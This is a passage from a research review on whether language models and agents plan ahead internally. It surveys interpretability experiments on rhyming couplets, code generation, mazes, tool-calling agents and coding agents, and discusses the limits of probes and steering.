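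The Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it can work out a complete route before it moves. When a coding agent explores, it doesn't know what its searches will return, so any plan it has must allow for several possible results. ForageWorld agents also have to explore, but nobody has shown that they use an internal plan to do it.

The two kinds of network also store information differently. The DRC can keep revising the same hidden state from one move to the next, but a transformer can't revise what it has computed for earlier tokens, so it would have to form an improved plan in the hidden states of new tokens. The DRC also stores information about each square at a matching place in its hidden state, so researchers know where to look, but a language model has no such layout for a repository.

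Sokoban's rules also make it fairly easy to guess that a planner would represent where the boxes will go. The coding agent's plan could be about the file it will edit, which is the obvious guess, or about a question it needs to answer, such as what the failing function should return. If the plan is about a question, a probe for the file could fail even though the agent had a plan.

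## Evidence from inside language models that are writing text

A plan's content is easier to guess in rhyming verse. The second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first, so a model that plans should represent the last word of the second line before it begins that line. A model could also produce a good couplet by improvising, writing whatever follows naturally and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

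### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model produced the second line, the researchers trained another network to approximate part of the model's computation using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern in the hidden states that often stands for a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

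The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and wrote the rest of the line to fit. When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model tended to end with "green". The same edit had no effect when they made it at the other tokens they tried. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", which comes several words before the rhyme and sets up the comparison.

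This meets all three conditions for an internal plan. The features represent a later word, they are active before the model writes it, and they influence the words in between.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line on an injected word 70% of the time. That figure measures how often Claude follows an inserted plan. Claude could make its own plans more or less often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the coming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or their tool may have missed the features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The poems show that a language model can plan a line, but not how often models do so.

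### Similar output from different processes

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the idea behind the rhyme experiment into two criteria that researchers can apply to other kinds of text:

- **Future-token encoding:** a feature that is active early on points to a later token. The researchers check this by translating the feature into the model's vocabulary and seeing whether the later token ranks near the top.
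- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature early on changes the next token, changes at least one other token along the way, and removes the later token from the text.

For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, had to write a function that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Its solution had the form `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the `1` selects the second item because Python counts from 0. A feature representing the `1` became active at the word `sorted` and was still active when the model was about to write the comma. When researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and ended the function without writing the `1`, so the program failed its test. The choice of a comma had depended on a representation of a token eight places later.

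The same model improvised when it completed the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line, but no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

The researchers also examined 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They concluded that the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next within a program. The researchers found no rule for when it switched.

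These results are direct evidence against inferring that similar outputs come from similar processes. Claude and Gemma wrote comparable couplets in different ways, and Gemma wrote correct programs in both ways. An agent that handles ten bug reports by listing, searching, reading and editing might likewise be planning on some and following a routine on others.

The criteria can miss plans that don't concern one particular token and can detect plans that aren't there. In a program to calculate tetrahedral numbers, for example, the researchers traced an apparent plan to write a `2` in the formula back to the word "find" in the request. If "find" came before "tetrahedral number", the model hadn't yet read which formula it needed, so the feature at "find" can't have been a plan to write the `2`.

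Planning also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers gave the 24 tasks they had classified to an earlier version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers task, it had features for the correct `2` and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

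### How common planning is

Maar and colleagues looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference at one token near the end of a new first line. Nearly all the models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all.

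That result alone is weak evidence of planning, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the last word, based on the earlier text, would also have used the altered rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the earlier words in the second line already made the rhyme more likely. They gave the model only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and had the model finish it. For example, they checked whether it would still complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with a word that rhymes with "brick". All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering tended to lead to the new rhyme.

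Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model at the question mark towards an answer that starts with a consonant, it wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, and they conclude that implicit planning is universal. But choosing an article requires information about only the word that follows it. In Gemma 2 9B, where they studied the mechanism for rhymes, the information about the rhyme usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

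Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion after studying five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

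Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five greatly improved models that had failed. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common. So the plan mattered mainly when the model would otherwise have defaulted to the wrong article. If agents work similarly, researchers should look for plans in tasks where the usual next step is a mistake.

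On couplets, steering made the larger Qwen models use a new rhyme about 40% of the time; they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. But the words the steered models wrote before the rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward, by representing the rhyme early, but show little backward planning, which would mean choosing earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. The largest model sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night" but rarely planned several tokens ahead.

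The two studies partly disagree because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the wording of the second could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during the test, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording.

Ma and Rui showed that a model can encode a rhyme at the line break without relying on it. They measured reliance with activation patching. At one token, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, then counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

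| Model | Switched after swap at last word of first line | Switched after swap at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads, which copy information between tokens, transfer most of it. Changing only what these heads copied from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

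The other models relied on the rhyme word itself. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. A coding agent could similarly rely on the bug report, rereading it at each step without storing a conclusion about it anywhere else.

Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the information at the line break also shapes the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' results suggest that it does in Gemma-3-27B, where steering at the line break scored nearly as well on their planning measures as steering at the rhyme word.

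### Features that are useful now and later

A probe can find information about a later word even if the model never prepared for it. Suppose a model is writing about a company's accounts. Its features for finance help it choose the next word, and they would also help a probe predict that "audit" will appear soon.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a model's current computation might help it predict later tokens. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later. To separate the two, they used "myopic" training, which prevents errors on later tokens from changing the computation at earlier ones and so does not reward preparation. They found little pre-caching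 in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger models.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained very small models on children's stories and found a clearer benefit from preparation. The average prediction error was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. The models learned simple grammar about equally well either way, so preparation seems to help with something more complex.

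They then tested features in Gemma-2-2B by removing each one at a position i and measuring how much the model's prediction of each later token changed. If dⱼ is the change for the token at position j, the ratio

Q = (Σ dⱼ for all j > i + 1) / dᵢ₊₁

is high for features that matter mainly after the next token. Rofin and colleagues also trained a simple predictor to name tokens up to five places beyond the next one. It relied less on features with a high Q than on features that the model was using for the next token. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead in language models doesn't come from implicit planning.

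That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. The features for "accountant" are useful immediately, for choosing "an", and again one word later. They meet the definition of an internal plan because they represent a later word and influence the present one, although their immediate use might make them look like breadcrumbs. A feature with no use until later would not meet that definition. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is therefore a good reason to distrust a successful probe, but a weaker objection to experiments in which changing a feature changes the intermediate words.

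Rofin and colleagues also tested their predictor on ordinary text, which often gives a model little reason to plan. In such text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. Their probes for the rhyme in couplets did far better over about the same distance.

### How far ahead, and how many options

The distance over which a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-3 on sentences from an invented grammar and on finding paths through random graphs. They compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

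I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here A summarises the computation before the model writes anything, and B summarises the hidden state from which it later chooses a particular token.

The mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens for the invented grammar, but stayed high for path-finding. On the shorter paths, the initial computation contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. This would be consistent with the model working backwards from the goal, but the second stop may also just have been easier to predict.

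Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether, when the model chose one correct path, its initial computation also contained information about the other. In models with standard training, this computation shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones.

The models therefore seem to represent more than one option before they start writing. They may not compare the options, though, since a procedure that marked every route leading back from the goal would give the same result. Like a probe's accuracy, mutual information doesn't measure whether a model uses what it represents.

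### Early steps and later plans

A model may also write its first steps before settling on the plan it later follows. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so the model relies on general expectations at first, and its plan becomes more definite as it writes more of its own text.

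Researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, starting from 69 different values. They used the models' hidden states to predict the third number ahead, which came eight tokens later. The fit improved as the lists grew, until the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's numbers and almost all of it in Qwen's.

This could be a plan becoming firmer, but at temperature zero, long lists may have settled into repetitive patterns, which are predictable without planning. Each prediction also used thousands of numbers from the hidden state but was fitted to only 69 lists, so some of the fit may be accidental.

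In another experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but when it continued from 64 numbers of its own, the average was 9.4. Qwen showed no reliable difference. Llama's early output was evidently biased here, but that alone doesn't show that its plan changed.

If Yan and colleagues are right, the coding agent's directory listing may reveal less about its later plan than any other step does. When the agent lists the directory, its history contains the user's request and the harness's instructions but almost nothing the agent has written itself. An agent could start every run the same way before it had a plan.

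### Planning several steps without writing

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps a model can plan without writing any of them down. Each graph has a central point with several branches of equal length. The model sees all the links in random order, along with a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the correct branch from the others, so the model has to connect the target to the centre through all the links between them.

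The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it feedback only on whether its final answer was right. They counted a depth as solved if the model did detectably better than chance.

| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 links |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on the task | 3 links |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the task | 5 links |
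| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not trained on the task | 7 links |

Xu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's written reasoning for this test. Stronger models have appeared since, so the present limit may be higher.

The limit comes partly from the difficulty of discovering a method. Models that failed when trained directly on graphs with six, seven or eight links could sometimes solve them after training on shallower graphs. Xu and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead after practising on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. A coding agent's training may include a similar mixture, since some bugs are much easier than others. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the path from the target back to the centre, it solved graphs with 20 links after only 20 training updates.

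These distances are short compared with an agent's run:

| Case | Distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing "an" for "accountant" | One word past the next |
| Writing a comma for a later `1` | 8 tokens |
| Choosing a rhyme at the line break | About 8 tokens |
| Finding a branch without writing | Up to 8 links |
| Listing a directory for a later edit | 3 actions, possibly thousands of tokens |

No experiment on text has shown a model planning a particular word thousands of tokens ahead. But a coding agent's plan doesn't have to include the exact words of its edit, and three actions is fewer steps than several models managed on the graphs. The agent also doesn't have to keep one plan throughout the run, since it could form the same plan again before each action.

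The comparison with graphs is imperfect. Planning in a repository is harder in one respect, because the model can see the whole graph but not the whole repository. It is easier in another, because recalling a familiar sequence such as "list, search, read, edit" takes much less computation than finding a new path.

Training may also affect how much a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the model always predicts the next word from the correct earlier words, even when it would have chosen badly. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more. Many coding agents were trained this way, so results from models writing couplets could underestimate how much those agents plan.

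## Evidence from inside language-model agents as they act

If an agent takes the same steps in every run because it forms the same plan each time, its hidden states should also become similar across runs. Researchers can check this by recording hidden states while the agent works, and they can also try to predict its later steps from those states, as they did with Sokoban and couplets.

### Hidden states that converge

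Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a Llama-3.1-70B agent ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA. They labelled fifty yes-or-no comparisons easy and the other fifty questions, which needed at least two rounds of retrieval, hard. The agent answered by searching for documents and reading them. At each step it wrote a thought, took an action and received a result.

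They recorded the hidden state h at the last token the agent wrote in each step. For each question, they then averaged the similarity of these states over all pairs of its n runs:

Sim = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|), which equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. Mehta and Datta compared this similarity with the coefficient of variation of the runs' step counts, which is low when behaviour is stable.

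At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states had more stable runs. The correlation between similarity and instability was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation in stability between questions. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and in the much smaller Phi-3 (−0.36 at step 4 and −0.58 at step 5). When Llama answered questions from another dataset, StrategyQA, the correlation reached −0.83 at step 3. Mehta and Datta chose the strongest layers after seeing the results, so these figures may overstate the link, although the original −0.35 correlation remained significant after a correction for the 55 combinations of step and layer they tried.

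Shared text could explain the link between hidden states and stability. A transformer's hidden states can differ between runs only if the text does, so runs that retrieve the same documents should have similar states. They should also behave similarly because they use the same evidence. Mehta and Datta found that the overlap in retrieved text between runs predicted stability (−0.63) better than the hidden states did. Once they controlled for this overlap, the link with hidden states disappeared. Even before this control, the link held only for easy questions (−0.57, compared with −0.02 for hard ones).

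This control may also remove evidence of planning, because an agent that makes the same plan in every run will tend to search for the same things and retrieve the same text. But if the overlap in text does come from planning, an observer could learn as much from the retrieved documents as from the hidden states.

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle on a strategy. They paused runs after step 3 and told the agent to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy", state it in its next thought and stick to it. For comparison, they continued one set of copies of these runs with a filler instruction of the same length, which told the agent to carry on as normal, and another set with nothing added.

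| | Nothing added | Filler | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in step count | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Hidden-state similarity at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was only 15% and was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the 28% may therefore reflect disruption caused by the filler. The instruction didn't improve the agent's accuracy.

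The filler made hidden states more alike but, if anything, made behaviour more variable. Adding the same paragraph to every run can evidently make hidden states more similar without making an agent settle on a strategy. Because the commitment instruction told the agent to state its strategy, any plan it produced was written.

Even if the link had survived every control, it would have shown only that the agent had settled, not that it had a plan. Suppose all ten runs of the coding agent have just found the same test file. Their hidden states will be similar and they will probably all read the file next, whether the agent is following a routine or has planned the edit. Cosine similarity measures how alike the states are but doesn't identify what they represent. Settling doesn't show competence either, since average similarity was about the same for questions the agent usually answered correctly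 (0.903) and for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.932).

Mehta and Datta propose a further experiment in which every run receives the same stored documents and only the agent's reasoning varies. If similar hidden states still accompanied stable behaviour, shared evidence couldn't explain the association. But a run that searched for something different would receive documents that didn't match its query, which could push it back towards the others. Researchers could avoid this by using only runs that had made the same searches up to that point. They would still have to work out whether the states represented later steps.

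### Reading a route through a visible maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues tried to read an agent's later moves directly. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, walked through mazes drawn in text. At each turn it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and moved one square. In the smallest mazes (7 squares wide), 97% of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest (15 squares wide).

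The researchers mirrored, rotated and transposed each maze, and swapped its start and goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. The agent therefore probably didn't rely on a habit tied to particular directions, such as trying right before left. But rotating a maze wouldn't affect a rule like "move to the open square closest to the goal" any more than it would affect a planned route.

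The agent was more easily distracted by objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association can't fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it collected keys much more often when it needed them.

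To find out what the agent represented, the researchers trained a small two-layer network to identify the contents of each square from the agent's hidden states just before it wrote its reasoning. The network classified up to about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls. A linear probe classified only 39% correctly.

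Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map, which could mean that the agent was acting sensibly on a mistaken representation of the maze. But overall, slightly more of the agent's moves were right in the real maze (about 87%) than on the decoded map (about 83%), so the decoded map may contain errors that the agent's own representation doesn't.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the hidden states at three tokens. It had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't use its guess for one move to work out the next. They counted a prediction as correct up to a given length only if every move up to that point was right. These are the results for hidden states recorded before the written reasoning:

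| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Decoder | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% |

After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time. It predicted sequences of up to four moves better than it had before the reasoning, but longer sequences worse. Its accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts what the hidden states encode from the whole maze towards the next move.

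Random guessing is a weak baseline for a sequence of moves. The figures in the table imply that once the decoder had the first move right, it got each of the next four right about 65% of the time, since (7.3/41.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.65. Some of that accuracy could come from predicting that the agent would keep moving in the same direction. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze, but this doesn't rule out straight-line prediction, which needs very little capacity. A stronger comparison would use a decoder trained on the maze alone, like the raw-board probes that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban.

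The experiments also didn't test whether the agent used the decoded route. The researchers replaced hidden states with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them at every layer always did. But replacing every layer across the description of the maze is much like showing the agent a different maze. It confirms that the agent's move depends on the maze, but not that it depends on a represented route. Testing that would require changing the later part of the represented route and seeing whether the first move changed.

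Walking through a fully visible maze isn't exploration either, because the agent has nothing to discover. Arghal and colleagues planned to include mazes where the agent could see only nearby squares, but dropped them because GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was nearly always about the next step and hardly ever about where it had been. GPT-5.1-Thinking had similar trouble. Newer models are better at this, and two of those that Park and colleagues tested reached the goal every time on maps they had to explore. Repeating the decoding experiment on a newer open model in partly hidden mazes would test planning during exploration much more directly.

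### Later steps in coding and customer service

Coding agents have to explore, and their runs are much longer. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded hidden states from 22,714 runs by two models on real bug reports and feature requests. They trained linear probes to predict whether the program would parse, pass its tests, fail fewer tests than at the start, or fail a test it had originally passed.

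Silva and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. For the current program, the best probes scored 0.83 for passing all the tests and 0.84 for failing fewer tests. Probes for the program's later state beat chance up to about 25 steps ahead, a range they call the agent's "latent programming horizon".

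Twenty-five steps is much further ahead than any distance tested in the experiments on text, but the probes could succeed without the agent having a plan. The typical run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program 25 steps later may often be the same as the current one. Some tasks are also harder than others, and a probe that recognised a hard bug could predict failing tests at any distance. Silva and colleagues kept each task's runs together in one part of the data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising individual tasks, but it could still learn what hard ones look like.

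They ran most tasks several times, so a stricter test could compare runs on the same bug whose programs fail the same tests at a given point but later turn out differently. Even then, the probes would be predicting whether the agent succeeds, and an agent could represent that it is likely to fail without having planned any particular step.

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe to predict, for any two tool calls in a run by Qwen3-32B, whether the earlier one had supplied information to the later one. For example, a customer-service agent might look up a user and then use the user's ID number to find an order. The probe scored 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a predictor given only the calls' positions in the run and 0.823 for one also given which tools they used.

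The probe used hidden states from both calls, so it shows that the model represents links between calls it has already made, but not that the agent anticipated the second call when it made the first. Sun and Kazakov also replaced hidden states at the earlier call with ones from a run that had a different link. This slightly changed the probe's output at the later call, but the agent's next tool call never changed in either Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. Sun and Kazakov therefore limit their claims to what the model represents.

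### Changing the next action

Interventions have worked much better on the action an agent is about to take. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool or just reply. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of request at one layer, which gave them a vector they could add to or subtract from the model's hidden states.

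They then used these numbers, without recalculating them, in customer-service conversations thousands of tokens long, with at least 16 tools available. Subtracting them from the agent's hidden state stopped 36.7% of the tool calls it would have made. Adding them produced a tool call in 70% of the turns where it would have replied in text. Random numbers of the same size had almost no effect (1.5% and 0%). This is strong evidence that the agent uses this part of its hidden state, but the effect is only on whether the next output is a tool call.

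Researchers can also influence which tool an agent calls. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the average hidden states for two tools and added it to the model's hidden state. Across eight models, this switched the call to the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of the pairs tested. At single points in recorded customer-service conversations, it switched the call 31% to 43% of the time.

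It is harder to show that a probe reads the model's choice of tool and not just the request. A separate text-comparison model that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did, which resembles the problem of shared evidence in Mehta and Datta's study. To separate the choice from the request, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools in the prompt, which sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request was the same. Only Gemma 3 4B of the three models tested clearly passed. Its hidden states matched the choice it made with the order shown 172 times and the choice it made with the other order 75 times. Qwen 3 4B tied at 76 each, and Llama 3.1 8B's result of 92 to 80 fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance.

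An agent's decision to call a tool can be detectable before the agent has written any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted the decision at that point with an AUROC above 0.90 for two models on two sets of tasks. Steering the models towards or away from a tool call changed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction.

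The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so this doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began.

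Other results suggest that a model can reach its decision through reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model deciding whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision immediately, with an AUROC of 0.997. When it reasoned first, the probe did little better than a text-only baseline for most of the reasoning, but its AUROC rose to 0.976 by the end.

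How early a mistake becomes predictable can also depend on the kind of mistake. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3-4B were barely predictable before the model's reasoning but much easier to predict at the end of it. Failures to make a needed call were already fairly predictable at the start. Researchers who look for a plan at only one point in a run could therefore miss it.

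In all these cases, the decision concerns the agent's current action, even if the agent writes many words before taking it. An internal plan for exploration would have to represent later steps. None of these experiments changed a representation of a later step, such as the coding agent's edit, to see whether the agent's current action changed.

### Internal methods and behavioural tests

Researchers disagree about whether better methods for looking inside agents are the right way forward. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, think they are needed, because existing methods depend on three assumptions that agents often violate:

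- **A few parts are responsible.** An agent's decision may depend on many parts of the model and many places in a long history.
- **Situations are comparable.** Activation patching needs two matched cases, but each action changes what the agent sees next, so two runs soon have little in common.
- **Everything relevant is inside the model.** The same computation can succeed or fail depending on what a website happens to contain.

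Aghzal and colleagues illustrate this with a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent was supposed to choose from a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its actions weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a car on a dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have. They describe this as committing to a strategy that doesn't suit the site, but a learned habit of starting with the search box would produce the same error.

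A probe predicted these errors before the agent wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Adjusting individual parts of the model corrected at most 8.9% of them. Steering with a probe's weights corrected up to 85%, but only 58% after the researchers changed the format of the action list, so the probe had evidently learned something about the format as well as the error.

This case is less damaging to existing methods than Aghzal and colleagues suggest. Correcting 58% of errors in an unfamiliar format is still a large effect, and Gong and colleagues' numbers worked in conversations very different from the requests they came from. Researchers can also create comparable situations by copying a run and changing one thing, as Mehta and Datta did after step 3. The copies then diverge, but researchers can still compare their first actions after the change. Steering the next action doesn't explain a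 strategy that develops over many steps, which is the harder problem.

Aghzal and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests are not enough, because they can show when an agent fails but not why, and may miss rare failures.

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start from behaviour. They consider internal methods "too fragile" to establish that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. A researcher typically lists the features of a mental state such as intention, finds a representation that seems to have them and concludes that the model has intentions. Friedman and Duede object that other mental states could fit the same evidence. For example, a person can treat a claim as true for practical purposes without believing it. The difference shows up only when the stakes or the evidence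 change, so researchers have to observe behaviour in many contexts.

When Claude writes a couplet, a rhyme word it doesn't end up using can still influence the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its chosen word in the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and choose a plan A that leaves it open. A second active option could therefore indicate either a lack of commitment or careful planning.

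Friedman and Duede also borrow an argument from neuroscience. Some fish find objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body, until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much more localised signals. They then used localised signals and found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but they want behavioural findings to determine what researchers look for.

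Their argument is convincing as advice about how to use internal methods. Changing the format in the web-agent study and shuffling the list of tools for Wu and colleagues' probes were both tests of this kind, and each exposed a weakness that was not apparent in the original results. But Kuhn's theorem still applies however many contexts researchers try, so behaviour can't replace internal evidence of whether an agent plans.

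Behavioural tests can still help researchers interpret what they find inside an agent. Suppose the coding agent's hidden states represent edits to both the parser and the configuration file. The agent might be undecided, or it might have chosen the parser and kept the configuration file as a fallback. Resampling from that point would help distinguish these cases, because only an undecided agent should edit each file in a substantial share of the restarts.
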